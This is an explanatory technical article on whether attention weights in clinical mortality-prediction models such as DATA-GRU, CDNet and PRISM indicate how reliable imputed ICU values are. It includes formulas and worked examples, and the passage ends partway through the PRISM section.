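# Attention weights as a sign of input reliability in clinical models, and the limits of attention as explanation

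## What are attention weights, and how do missing values enter a clinical model?

An attention weight is a number that a neural network computes to scale how much of an input or internal vector enters the next step of its calculation. Attention spread from machine translation in the mid-2010s and soon reached medicine, where researchers train networks on electronic health records to predict, for example, whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. These networks usually need a number in every position of their input. Hospital records rarely provide them all, because most possible measurements were never taken, so software fills the gaps with estimates.

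*Compound Density Networks for Risk Prediction using Electronic Health Records* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) presents a mortality model that attaches attention weights to the values it estimates in place of missing ones. The paper says of a display of these weights, "The larger the attention scores, the more reliable the imputed values." If the weights did indicate reliability, a doctor could use them to see which values to distrust. Whether they do depends on how values come to be missing and how networks compute the weights.

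### How much of an intensive-care record is missing

Hospital staff measure what a patient's condition calls for. A bedside monitor follows heart rate all day, whereas a glucose test takes a blood sample and usually a reason. To feed a stay into a model, researchers cut it into time slots and put each measurement in its slot. A number that staff measured and recorded is an observed value. The missing rate of a feature is the share of its possible entries that nobody recorded. Liu and colleagues counted these rates for the first 48 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital:

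| Feature | Missing rate |
|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 26.8% |
| Heart rate | 27.4% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 30.9% |
| Temperature | 78.1% |
| Glucose | 83.0% |
| pH of the blood | 91.6% |
| Height | 99.8% |
| Capillary refill rate | 99.8% |

Eleven of their 17 features have missing rates above 75%, and the average over all 17 is about 68%. Capillary refill, the speed at which colour returns to a pressed fingertip, has a real reading in roughly one entry out of 450. Height is just as sparse, but its gaps hardly matter because one measurement holds for the whole stay. A high missing rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how bad the estimates are.

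Missingness rates also depend on the width of the time slots. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues used four-hour windows for children on ventilators in San Francisco and found only 18.2% of entries empty across 99 variables. Rates still ranged from zero for age and sex, through 0.7% for pulse, to 76.5% for the white blood cell count.

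Four public datasets recur in this research. MIMIC-III holds 53,423 intensive-care stays by 38,597 patients. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which covers the same hospital from 2008 to 2022 and holds 94,458 stays by 65,366 people. The eICU Collaborative Research Database has 200,859 stays at 208 hospitals across the United States. The PhysioNet 2012 dataset has 12,000 stays and comes from a competition. Entrants received up to 42 variables from the first 48 hours of adult stays and had to predict death in hospital (Silva, Moody and colleagues, 2012, *Predicting Mortality of ICU Patients*).

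Observed values in these collections can also be wrong. Johnson and colleagues did not clean the data and warn that implausible values may remain. In the PhysioNet records, two methods of measuring blood pressure sometimes gave different readings at almost the same minute.

### Why values are missing, and what fills the gaps

Statisticians usually sort missing data into three types by the reason for the gap, which Digitale and colleagues illustrate with hospital examples. A value is missing completely at random if the reason has nothing to do with the patient, such as a laboratory technician forgetting to record a result. A value is missing at random if the chance of a gap depends on information that is in the record. In their example, whether a patient's height is missing is related to the patient's weight and sex, which are both recorded. The name is confusing because such gaps are often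 far from random.

The third mechanism, missing not at random, is difficult to handle because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. For example, lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and a clinician who expects a normal result may not order the test. Patients without a lactate test will then tend to have lower lactate than patients with one, so an average over the recorded tests is too high for them, and we can't tell from the recorded tests alone by how much. The missing test also provides information, because it reflects a clinician's judgement that the patient was probably fine. Researchers call this informative missingness, and a trained network can detect it. Digitale and colleagues consider health-record data likely to be missing not at random.

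An imputed value is an estimate used in place of a value nobody recorded. For example, if a patient's glucose was 180 mg/dL at hour 2 and nobody tested it at hour 8, a model that needs a number for hour 8 has to use an estimate.

- Mean imputation enters the average over the training patients, perhaps 140, and ignores the patient's own reading.
- Last observation carried forward enters 180.
- Multiple imputation fits a statistical model to the recorded data and draws several candidates, say 150, 171 and 128. The analyst can average them, or run the prediction once for each and average the predictions.
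- A Gaussian process treats the patient's glucose as a smooth curve near the measured points and returns a best estimate for hour 8 together with a variance, which grows with the distance from the nearest measurement. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, mention an earlier sepsis model that prepared its inputs this way.

Mean imputation and carrying the last observation forward replace a missing value with a single number. Multiple imputation and Gaussian processes also estimate how uncertain the replacement is, but a network can use that estimate only if its designers supply it.

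To measure the error in such estimates, Digitale and colleagues filled every gap in the data of 886 children, treated the result as the truth, and then deleted values under different mechanisms and in different amounts. This produced 300 datasets with missing values for each outcome they predicted. With every variable divided by its standard deviation, carrying the last value forward cut the mean squared error by 0.41 on average compared with mean imputation. An imputation method based on random forests (large collections of decision trees) cut it by 0.33. The amount of missing data mattered more than the mechanism. The test somewhat favoured carrying forward, because the team had built its "complete" data partly from neighbouring measurements, but the method also did well on values that were present in the original records. It worked best for variables that change slowly.

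In that study, a poor estimate of a patient's true value could still be a useful model input, which matters for attention. Mean imputation had the largest error of all the methods, yet a model built from decision trees predicted whether a child could come off the ventilator almost as well with it as with carried-forward values. Digitale and colleagues suggest that filling every gap with the same constant leaves a pattern that the algorithm can use.

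### How a network computes attention weights

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, set out the form of attention that later clinical models inherited. Their network translated English into French. Before it produced each French word, a small sub-network gave every English position $j$ a score $e_j$ for how well that position matched the word to come. The softmax function then turned the scores into weights:

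$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

The network carried on with the weighted sum $c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$, where $h_j$ is the internal vector for position $j$.

If three hourly patient records replace the words and have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If each record contained only a heart rate, with values of 110, 90 and 80, the next step would receive their weighted average, about 102.

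Softmax weights always add up to one, so each weight is a share of the total. Removing the third record raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, although nothing about those two records has changed. An even split over 48 hourly records gives each about 0.02, so a weight of 0.1 is large there but small among three records. For the same reason, it is risky to compare weights between patients with different numbers of records.

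The formula does not distinguish measured numbers from estimated ones, though designers can build that distinction into the scores. Training adjusts the scoring sub-network along with the rest of the network to improve the final predictions, without a correct set of weights to match. Heo and colleagues warn that weights learned under such weak supervision may emphasize the wrong inputs.

Bahdanau and colleagues read the weights as the importance of each source word, an interpretation that a reader who knows both languages can check. When their network produced the French "zone" while translating "European Economic Area", it put the weight on "Area", as such a reader would expect. Heo and colleagues point out that the link between input and output is seldom this clear in risk prediction. Even in the translation network, a weight on the vector $h_j$ is only loosely a weight on the word at position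 $j$, because $h_j$ held information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around that position.

Clinical models apply attention weights at different points, and what a weight can mean depends on the point. A weight across time steps applies to a whole hour or visit, so it cannot distinguish glucose from heart rate within that period. Weighting features instead gives each measurement its own weight.

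Weights between tokens come from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. A token is a unit of input: a piece of a word in text, and in a clinical model perhaps a single measurement or a single hour. The network computes three vectors from each token, a query, a key and a value ("value" here has nothing to do with a laboratory value). The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, and the whole calculation is

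$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the vectors of all tokens and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which could push the softmax into a region where training stalls. A designer can also shut a token out completely by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Vaswani and colleagues did this to hide words that the network had yet to produce, and the same device can hide empty entries in a patient record.

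The encoder in that paper has six layers with eight attention heads each, so it produces 48 tables of weights for a single sentence. Anyone who wants one weight per input has to choose a table or a way to combine them. Vaswani and colleagues nonetheless suggested that attention could, as a side benefit, make models more interpretable.

### RETAIN and attention as a clinical explanation

Interpretation had already become the main selling point in medicine a year earlier. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed a network to predict heart failure from the diagnosis, medication and procedure codes of a patient's earlier visits, and to show which codes drove the prediction. They tested it on 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without. Its AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, was 0.87. An ordinary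 recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, also reached 0.87, so adding the explanation did not reduce accuracy. Logistic regression reached 0.79. The test involved no imputed laboratory values, because the inputs were codes, which are either present or absent.

RETAIN first turns the codes of visit $j$, written $x_j$, into a shorter vector $v_j = W_{emb}x_j$, the embedding. Two recurrent networks then read the embeddings backwards, from the latest visit to the earliest. One produces a single softmax weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit. The other produces $\beta_j$, a list with one weight for each coordinate of the embedding. These second weights lie between −1 and 1, so they can reverse a sign as well as shrink a number. The model forms the sum

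$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and computes the risk from $Wc + b$, with $W$ a set of output coefficients and $b$ a constant.

Choi and colleagues call $\beta$ the variable-level attention, but its entries belong to coordinates of the embedding, each of which mixes many medical codes. To get back to a single code or measurement $k$, they take the calculation apart:

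$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k}$$

The contribution of variable $k$ at visit $j$ is the product of both attention weights, the variable's embedding, the output coefficients and the input.

A small example shows how much a code's contribution can differ from its attention weight. Suppose a visit has $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = (0.5, -0.4)$, and the output coefficients are $(1.5, 1.0)$. A code with the embedding $(2, 0)$ contributes 0.9, while a code from the same visit with the embedding $(1, 2)$ contributes −0.03. Both codes have the same attention weights, but the first raises the risk thirty times as much as the second lowers it. Choi and colleagues note that $\alpha$ alone shows which visit is influential but not why. Even that is a generous reading of $\alpha$, because a visit made up of codes like the second would keep its weight of 0.6 and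 barely change the prediction.

In the reviews of *RETAIN* (2016) published by NIPS, a machine-learning conference, a peer reviewer noted another weakness. Multiplying a visit's $\alpha$ by a constant and dividing its $\beta$ weights by the same constant leaves the sum $c$ unchanged. For example, suppose two visits each have an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and all their $\beta$ weights are 0.3. The prediction is the same if the first visit has an $\alpha$ of 0.75 and $\beta$ weights of 0.2, and the second has an $\alpha$ of 0.25 and $\beta$ weights of 0.6. A chart of $\alpha$ would show equal weights in the first case and a three-to-one ratio in the second.

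The contribution formula avoids this problem because it uses the product of the two. However, Choi and colleagues hold $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed when they calculate a contribution, while in the running model a change to one code also changes the weights, because both recurrent networks read the embeddings. The formula also treats an imputed glucose value $x_{j,k}$ exactly like a measured one.

To show that the explanations made sense, the paper presented one patient, who had skin problems for some time and then heart-rhythm, valve and coronary disease. The skin codes contributed little to the prediction, and the heart codes contributed a lot. One reviewer called such evidence anecdotal, and another objected that it rested on a single person. The example shows that the explanation is plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects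 what the model's output depends on. Researchers have disputed the faithfulness of such explanations ever since.

### Reliability, relevance and influence

The phrase "this input matters" can refer to at least three properties. An input's reliability is how close the number given to the model is likely to be to the patient's true value. Its relevance is how much knowing the true value would help predict the outcome. Its influence is how much the model's output changes when the input is changed or removed.

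Suppose a hypothetical patient is 30 hours into intensive care, and a model predicts that she has a 20% risk of death. Staff measured her height on admission. Nobody ordered a lactate test, so the software entered the average from the training data, but her true lactate is dangerously high. Her last glucose test was 20 hours ago, and the software carried the result forward, although her glucose has since fallen.

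| Input | Reliability | Relevance | Influence (shift in predicted risk when the entry changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, measured | High | Low | None |
| Lactate, filled with the average | Low | High | 1 percentage point |
| Glucose, carried forward | Low | Modest | 9 percentage points |

The stale glucose value affects the prediction most. Lactate is relevant but has little influence here, because the training data contained so few real lactate results that the model learned to make little use of them.

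If attention weights tracked reliability, height would have the largest weight; if they tracked relevance, lactate would; and if they tracked influence, glucose would. An intensive-care doctor would probably find the lactate ranking the most plausible, but it would be an unfaithful account of this model's output. The weights alone do not show which of the three properties they track, so the claim that a larger weight marks a more reliable value needs separate evidence.

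## How are attention weights made to depend on the uncertainty of an imputed value?

An attention layer that receives only a grid of numbers cannot directly distinguish estimates from measurements. To make its weights depend on uncertainty, designers give every entry an unreliability score, usually a variance, which is zero for observed values. *DATA-GRU* (Tan, Ye and colleagues, 2020) computes the score with a Gaussian process, while Liu and colleagues' CDNet uses a neural network that outputs a distribution for each missing value. The remaining steps are nearly the same in both models, which subtract the score from one, multiply by learned coefficients, and convert the result into a weight. Liu and colleagues interpret a larger weight as a sign of a more reliable estimate.

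### DATA-GRU: a weight from Gaussian-process variance

DATA-GRU predicts death from laboratory results and bedside observations. It is built around a gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent network. Tan and colleagues kept the records at their irregular times and multiplied the network's memory by $1/\log(e+\Delta t)$, where $\Delta t$ is the time since the previous record, so that the memory fades over long gaps.

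Before the network runs, a Gaussian process fills the gaps. It handles one variable at a time, so a pH reading does not help to estimate a missing lactate. Given a patient's measured values $X$, the estimate for a missing time $t_*$ and its variance are

$$E[x_*] = k_*^{T}(K+\delta^2 I)^{-1}X$$

$$\mathrm{Var}[x_*] = k(t_*,t_*) - k_*^{T}(K+\delta^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

The kernel $k$ is a function that sets how closely the values at two times should resemble each other. $K$ holds the kernel for every pair of measurement times, $k_*$ holds it for the missing time paired with each measurement time, and $\delta^2$ is the assumed noise in a measurement. The score $u$ is the variance if the value is imputed and zero if it is observed. The network then computes

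$$c = 1-u, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_u c + b_u), \qquad x^u = \alpha \odot x$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It acts on each entry separately, so these weights do not have to sum to 1 as softmax weights do.

Suppose a patient's only glucose result comes from hour 2 and is two standard deviations above the average. Let the kernel be $\exp(-d^2/72)$ for times $d$ hours apart, with no measurement noise, $W_u = 4$ and $b_u = -2$.

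| Hour | Glucose entry (standard deviations above average) | Score $u$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (measured) | 2.00 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.21 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

With these coefficients, the weight falls as the estimate becomes less certain, as Tan and colleagues intended. They explain that they learn $W_u$ and $b_u$ instead of using $c$ directly because $c$ can rank the entries within one variable's series by quality but cannot identify which variables are important. The weight is therefore meant to combine reliability with relevance, so the model can be working as intended when it gives a low weight to a measured but uninformative variable or a high weight to a poorly estimated but informative one.

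DATA-GRU also has a separate branch that does not use the variance. This branch removes the imputed values and computes another set of weights, the "symptom-aware" attention, from the pattern of the remaining measurements. A later layer merges the two branches.

### CDNet: a weight from a mixture of distributions

CDNet first puts a learned placeholder in every gap. A gated recurrent unit reads the prefilled record and produces an internal vector for each time slot. From that vector, a mixture density network computes $K$ normal distributions for each entry. Distribution $k$ has a mean $\mu_k$, a variance $\sigma_k^2$ and a share $\beta_k$, and the shares add up to one. The imputed value is a weighted sum of noisy draws:

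$$\hat{X} = \sum_k \beta_k\,(\mu_k + \sigma_k\,\xi), \qquad \xi \sim N(0,1)$$

The unreliability score, written $\varphi$, is the average of the variances, $\sum_k \beta_k \sigma_k^2$, for an imputed value and zero for an observed one. The weights are

$$\gamma = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_\gamma(1-\varphi)+b_\gamma\big)$$

The model multiplies the estimates by these weights and passes them through one more layer:

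$$\hat{X}^{RAN} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{RAN}(\gamma \odot \hat{X}) + b_{RAN}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. CDNet then combines the result with the measured values and passes the completed record to a final network, which predicts death.

$W_\gamma$ is a full table with a row and a column for each of the 17 features, so the weight on glucose can depend on the score of any other feature. $W_{RAN}$ is also a full table. It mixes the weighted features, so the number in the glucose position is generally not the glucose estimate multiplied by the glucose weight. An estimate with a smaller weight can therefore contribute more to the result. For example, an estimate with a weight of 0.2 and a coefficient of 5 in $W_{RAN}$ contributes twice as much as an equal estimate with a weight of 0.5 and a coefficient of 1.

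### Do the weights improve the predictions?

Both teams ran ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a model and measure how much worse it performs. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model and task | Without the mechanism | With it |
|---|---|---|
| DATA-GRU, MIMIC-III, death in hospital | 0.893 | 0.913 |
| DATA-GRU, eICU, first day of data | 0.822 | 0.826 |
| DATA-GRU, eICU, first six days of data | 0.881 | 0.891 |
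| CDNet, MIMIC-III, first 24 hours of data | 0.756 | 0.771 |
| CDNet, MIMIC-III, first 48 hours of data | 0.754 | 0.767 |

CDNet's AUPRC at 48 hours rose from 0.341 to 0.353. Its AUROC gains are about as large as the standard deviation between runs (roughly 0.012), but each figure is an average of ten runs, so the gains are probably more than noise. DATA-GRU's standard deviations are 0.005 on MIMIC-III and 0.002 to 0.003 on eICU. Its gain on the first day of eICU data is barely larger than the eICU standard deviation.

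Some part of the added mechanism therefore helps, but it is less clear that the variance does. The score is exactly zero for a measured value and positive for an estimate, so it also identifies which values hospital staff measured. The version of DATA-GRU without the mechanism received the filled-in record without this information. Because missingness is so informative in hospital records, knowing which values were measured could alone produce much of the gain.

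Other comparisons by Tan and colleagues also suggest that, for one of their tasks, the pattern of measurements helps about as much as the size of the variance. Symptom-aware attention uses only the pattern. Adding it to a model that read only the original records raised the AUROC for death within a day of the observation period from 0.901 to 0.925. Adding the variance-based attention to a model that read the imputed records raised it from 0.902 to 0.927. For death in hospital, the gains were 0.008 from the pattern and 0.020 from the variance-based weights, so the size of the variance may contribute more there. A cleaner test would compare weights computed from a yes-or-no flag with weights computed from the variance, but neither ablation includes that control. CDNet's comparison is even harder to interpret because removing its attention also removes the extra layer $W_{RAN}$.

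Two models from an overlapping group of researchers at Korea University come closer to separating the effects. Both attach a standard deviation to each estimate and compute the weight as

$$\exp\{-\max(0,\; W u + b)\}$$

Jun, Mulyadi and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Gated Stochastic Sequential Model for EHR Mortality Prediction*, use the term "uncertainty-gated attention" for attention weights that depend on the uncertainty of an imputed value. They feed the weights into the recurrent network as additional inputs. On the PhysioNet 2012 data, replacing a standard recurrent cell with theirs raised the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.832. But unlike the standard cell, theirs also receives a missingness mask, a table of ones and zeros that marks the measured entries.

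Mulyadi, Jun and Suk (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational-Recurrent Imputation Network for Clinical Time Series*, compared versions of their network with and without the uncertainty weight, giving both the mask. With 10% of the training values deleted, adding the weight raised the AUROC from 0.8311 to 0.8347 on PhysioNet and from 0.8634 to 0.8650 on MIMIC-III. With 5% deleted, it lowered the AUROC on MIMIC-III from 0.8620 to 0.8616. They repeated all the tests with bidirectional networks. Across the eight comparisons, the change ranged from a loss of 0.0004 to a gain of 0.0056, smaller than the standard deviations between test folds, which ranged from 0.007 to 0.018.

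The gain was 0.038 when the mask was added along with the uncertainty weight, and at most 0.006 when the versions with and without the weight both had the mask. The models differ in other respects, so this is not a controlled comparison. It suggests that much of the benefit credited to uncertainty weighting comes from the mask, which marks the values that were measured rather than imputed.

### The patients behind the readings

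To show that large weights mark reliable values, the two teams rely on displays of individual patients, since better prediction alone would not show this.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia patient from MIMIC-III who died after 18 days and for whom DATA-GRU predicted a risk of 0.906. The average attention weight was higher in the first several records, which they attribute to staff measuring many variables at the time. They then ranked all 50 variables by weight. The top five were the Braden score (a nurse's rating of the risk of bedsores), carbon dioxide, an item named "calprevflg", oxygen saturation, and variation in red blood cell size. Because most of these are related to pneumonia, they conclude that the attention identifies important variables.

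These readings interpret high weights on early records as a sign of reliability, but high weights on carbon dioxide and oxygen saturation as a sign of relevance. The item "calprevflg" fits the relevance reading poorly, because its name suggests a flag in the charting software, which may be reliable as a record but is an unlikely sign of pneumonia. With only one patient and no advance prediction of which variables would get the highest weights, almost any list of top variables would have included something with a known link to the disease.

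To examine CDNet, Liu and colleagues discuss the first 20 records of each of two randomly chosen patients. They observe that "less reliable imputed values are assigned lower weights in the two patient journeys". They do not compare the weights with the errors of the estimates, or report how closely the weights follow $\varphi$ over the whole dataset. If "less reliable" means "has a larger $\varphi$", the observation describes how the attention layer behaved for two patients, but does not show whether $\varphi$ is a good measure of error.

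Mulyadi and colleagues instead traced predictions back to the inputs to see how much each input contributed. Estimates with high uncertainty tended to contribute less than observed values did. This suggests that their model behaves as intended, although the evidence is again a set of plots, without a count of how often the pattern holds.

### What the formulas allow

Neither DATA-GRU nor CDNet forces a weight to fall as the score rises. Training sets $W$ and $b$, and both can be positive or negative. Suppose CDNet's formula has three features, no bias, and a softmax across the features of one time slot. (The paper does not specify whether the softmax runs across features or across time, but the same arithmetic applies either way.) Each feature's own score then has a coefficient of one if $W_\gamma$ is the identity matrix $I$, and minus one if it is $-I$.

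| Feature | Score $\varphi$ | Weight if $W_\gamma = I$ | Weight if $W_\gamma = -I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, measured | 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Glucose, imputed | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Lactate, imputed | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With $-I$, which the architecture allows just as readily, the least certain estimate has the largest weight. DATA-GRU's sigmoid can reverse in the same way. Changing the coefficients in the earlier glucose example to $W_u = -4$ and $b_u = 2$ gives the measured value a weight of 0.12 and the estimate at hour 20 a weight of 0.88.

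The ranking of features can stop reflecting uncertainty even without a reversed sign. If $W_\gamma$ stays at $I$ but training adds a bias of 2 for lactate, because lactate is a strong predictor of death, the weights become 0.19 for heart rate, 0.16 for glucose and 0.65 for lactate. A higher uncertainty score still lowers a feature's own weight, but the ranking between features now mostly reflects the bias.

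Even the comparison within a feature can fail in CDNet, because softmax makes each feature's weight depend on the other features' scores. In the earlier example with $W_\gamma = I$ and no bias, if nobody records the heart rate in the next hour, its score rises from 0 to 0.9 while the scores of the other two features stay the same.

| Feature | Weight when heart rate is measured | Weight when heart rate is imputed |
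|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Glucose | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Lactate | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The weight on glucose rises from 0.36 to 0.49 although the uncertainty of the glucose estimate has not changed. A doctor who took the weights as a guide to reliability would trust the glucose value more in the second hour only because the heart rate was missing. DATA-GRU avoids this effect as long as each variable's weight depends only on its own score. If $W_u$ has entries that link variables, one variable's score can still shift another's weight.

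One argument for these designs is that training should teach the network to give noisy inputs less weight, even if the design does not enforce this, because relying on them makes its predictions of death worse. Linear models give this some support. If the random error in a predictor has the same variance as the predictor's true values, its best coefficient is half what it would be without the error.

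But that result holds for noise added to a true value. A Gaussian process has already pulled its estimate towards the average in proportion to the uncertainty. In the glucose example, a value two standard deviations from the average at hour 2 led to an estimate only 0.02 standard deviations from it by hour 20. In a linear model that uses such a best estimate, the ideal coefficient does not shrink any further. A weight of 0.12 would reduce the 0.02 to 0.003 and a weight of 0.88 would leave it at 0.020, so training would only weakly favour one over the other. The argument for giving uncertain values less weight is stronger for CDNet, because it adds random noise of size $\sigma_k$ to its estimates and a lower weight reduces that noise.

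Informative missingness can also affect the weights. A large variance for lactate may indicate that nobody was worried about the patient, and the network can use the weight to pass on that information. Whether this raises or lowers the weight depends on the data, not on how accurate the estimate is.

The learned coefficients would largely settle the matter. If the diagonal entries of $W_\gamma$ were positive and about equal, and the other entries and the biases were close to zero, Liu and colleagues' interpretation would hold within a time slot. Neither they nor Tan and colleagues report the coefficients.

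### Whether the scores measure reliability

Even if training produces weights that fall as the uncertainty score rises, the weights can only be as good as the score. Such scores do contain some information. Jun and colleagues found correlations of 0.406 and 0.338 between their scores and the actual imputation error on PhysioNet, although this tested the scores and not the weights. The scores in DATA-GRU and CDNet, however, leave out important sources of error.

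The variance formula of the Gaussian process uses the measurement times but not the measured values $X$. Consider two patients with glucose tests at hours 2 and 8. One has readings of 140 and 142 mg/dL, and the other has readings of 60 and 320. With the kernel used above, the variance at hour 5 is 0.03 for both, so both estimates look almost as good as a measurement. Yet an estimate halfway between 60 and 320 could easily be off by 100. If software fits the kernel to each patient, the readings do affect the variance through the kernel's settings, but Tan and colleagues do not describe how they chose the settings. With a fixed kernel, the score essentially measures how far away in time the nearest measurements are.

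CDNet's score has a different gap. The variance of a mixture of distributions has two parts:

$$\sum_k \beta_k\sigma_k^2 \;+\; \sum_k \beta_k(\mu_k-\bar{\mu})^2, \qquad \bar{\mu}=\sum_k\beta_k\mu_k$$

CDNet uses only the left-hand term, which is the average variance of the distributions. It omits the right-hand term, which measures how far apart their means are. Suppose a patient's glucose is either very high or, if a nurse has given insulin, rather low. Two equally likely distributions could describe this, with means of 1.5 and −1.5 and a variance of 0.04 each. CDNet would impute a value near 0, which has almost no probability under either distribution, and would give it a score of 0.04, although the full variance is 2.29.

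Nor does the imputation loss teach the network to get the variances right. CDNet trains its estimates with the squared error between the noisy sample and a target. Noise can only add to the expected squared error, so this loss pushes the variances towards zero however wrong the estimates are. The usual remedy is to train with a likelihood, which penalises a model both for being wrong with confidence and for being needlessly vague. Take a single distribution whose mean is off by one unit:

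| Variance the model assigns | Expected squared error | Negative log-likelihood (without the constant) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.85 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.82 |

The squared error is lowest for the smallest variance, whereas the likelihood is highest for a variance of 1, which matches the actual error. The target is also a problem, because CDNet compares its output with an embedding of the prefilled record, which has learned placeholders in the gaps instead of true values. Liu and colleagues train the whole model together, so the mortality loss affects the variances too, but it moves them towards whatever values improve the prediction of death.

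Liu and colleagues describe $\varphi$ as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and would not be removed by collecting more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of uncertainty in imputation, distinguishes between two kinds of unreliable estimate. Some values cannot be predicted from the rest of the record, while others are uncertain because the features are sparse or the model's assumptions are strong. Staff hardly ever record capillary refill, so a network has little chance to learn how to estimate it, and $\varphi$ is not designed to reflect that. Liu and colleagues also list capillary refill among five categorical features, whereas the normal distributions behind $\varphi$ assume a continuous quantity.

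Both models give every observed value a score of zero. Tan and colleagues justify this by saying that actual records are reliable compared with imputed ones, which is fair as a rule of thumb. But a heart rate of 80 mistyped as 800 would count as fully reliable, even though an estimate between two good readings would be much closer to the truth. The zero score is also inconsistent with DATA-GRU's own Gaussian process, which allows for measurement noise through $\delta^2$. With $\delta^2 = 0.1$, the process would assign the true value underlying an isolated measurement a variance of 0.09, but DATA-GRU sets the score to zero.

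### Later designs

In the two Korean models, as in DATA-GRU and CDNet, the weight can either rise or fall as uncertainty increases. The rectifier, the $\max(0,\cdot)$ in their formula, only stops the weight from exceeding one. Raising the uncertainty score from 0 to 0.8 lowers the weight from 1 to 0.45 when $W=1$ and $b=0$, but raises it from 0.37 to 0.82 when $W=-1$ and $b=1$. Jun and colleagues restricted $W$ to a diagonal matrix so that each variable's weight depends only on its own uncertainty. This made little difference to the predictions, with an AUROC of 0.832 for the diagonal version and 0.829 for the full one.

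In 2021 Tan, Ye and colleagues, in *Cooperative Joint Attentive Network for Patient Outcome Prediction*, presented CJANet, a successor to DATA-GRU. It again fills the gaps with a Gaussian process, takes the width $v$ of the 95% confidence interval for each estimate, and converts it to a quality score:

$$q = \frac{v_{max}-v}{v_{max}-v_{min}}$$

The maximum and minimum come from the same variable's series, so the most certain entry in every series scores 1 and the least certain scores 0. As a result, the scores can no longer be compared between variables. For example, if the interval widths run from 0.1 to 0.2 for heart rate and from 0.5 to 1.9 for lactate, the least certain heart-rate estimate scores 0 and the most certain lactate estimate scores 1, even though the heart-rate estimate is more certain.

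CJANet converts each series into frequencies, roughly its slow and fast fluctuations, and computes a weight for each frequency, rather than each value, from the quality scores at all times. The coefficients can again have either sign. The last step, batch normalization, rescales the weights and can take them below zero or above one. A weight in CJANet therefore cannot mark any particular glucose value as trustworthy. The case study covers one stroke patient, and Tan and colleagues connect the most heavily weighted variables to stroke in the same way they connected the earlier ones to pneumonia.

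The CJANet experiments also compared DATA-GRU with GRU-D, an older network that uses a missingness mask and elapsed time but no variance. On MIMIC-III, DATA-GRU again did better, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.884 for death in hospital. On the records of 6,367 patients with bleeding ulcers at a Hong Kong hospital, it did worse than GRU-D at all six prediction horizons, with 0.922 against 0.926 at four months and 0.870 against 0.882 at two years. Evidently, a model with variance-based weights does not always outperform one without them.

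More recent work has tended to assess reliability without using attention weights. In *Impute With Confidence*, Weatherhead and Goldenberg (2025) run an imputation network 16 times with random parts switched off and use the standard deviation of the 16 outputs as the uncertainty. They leave the value missing if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Their networks contain attention layers, but the uncertainty is not derived from the attention weights, so the method does not require anyone to interpret them. *SafeImpute* (2026) criticises earlier imputation methods for minimising reconstruction error while overlooking reliability. It selects trustworthy estimates with conformal selection, a statistical procedure designed to limit the share of unreliable estimates among those selected.

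It is easy to build a weight that can only decrease. *ReTAMamba* (Kim and Park, 2026) gives an observed entry a weight of one and makes the weight of a missing entry decay exponentially with the time since the last measurement. The formula keeps the decay rate positive, so training can change how fast the weight falls but cannot make it rise. However, the formula does not use the variance of the imputed value.

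## What happens when reliability is inferred from missing rates and elapsed time?

DATA-GRU and CDNet have to model a missing value before they can assign it a variance. Missing rates and elapsed time are simpler to obtain because a program can calculate them from the record's timestamps. PRISM combines both with an attention weight to produce a score called feature confidence. ReTAMamba uses only elapsed time and keeps the result separate from attention.

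### How PRISM computes feature confidence

PRISM predicts death in hospital and readmission within 30 days, and it fills gaps by carrying the last observation forward. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PRISM*, define feature confidence as "the reliability of the input feature values for each patient and each visit", where a visit is one time slot of the record. For feature $i$ at time $t$, the score is

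$$C_{i,t} = \begin{cases}\tanh\left(\dfrac{\alpha_{i,t}}{\omega_{i,t}}\right) & \text{if staff have measured the feature before}\\[2ex] \beta\,\rho_i & \text{if they never have}\end{cases}$$

$$\omega_{i,t} = \gamma_i \log\big(e + (1-\alpha_{i,t})\,\tau_{i,t}\big)$$

- $\tau_{i,t}$ is the time since the patient's last measurement of the feature, and is zero if staff measured it in the current slot.
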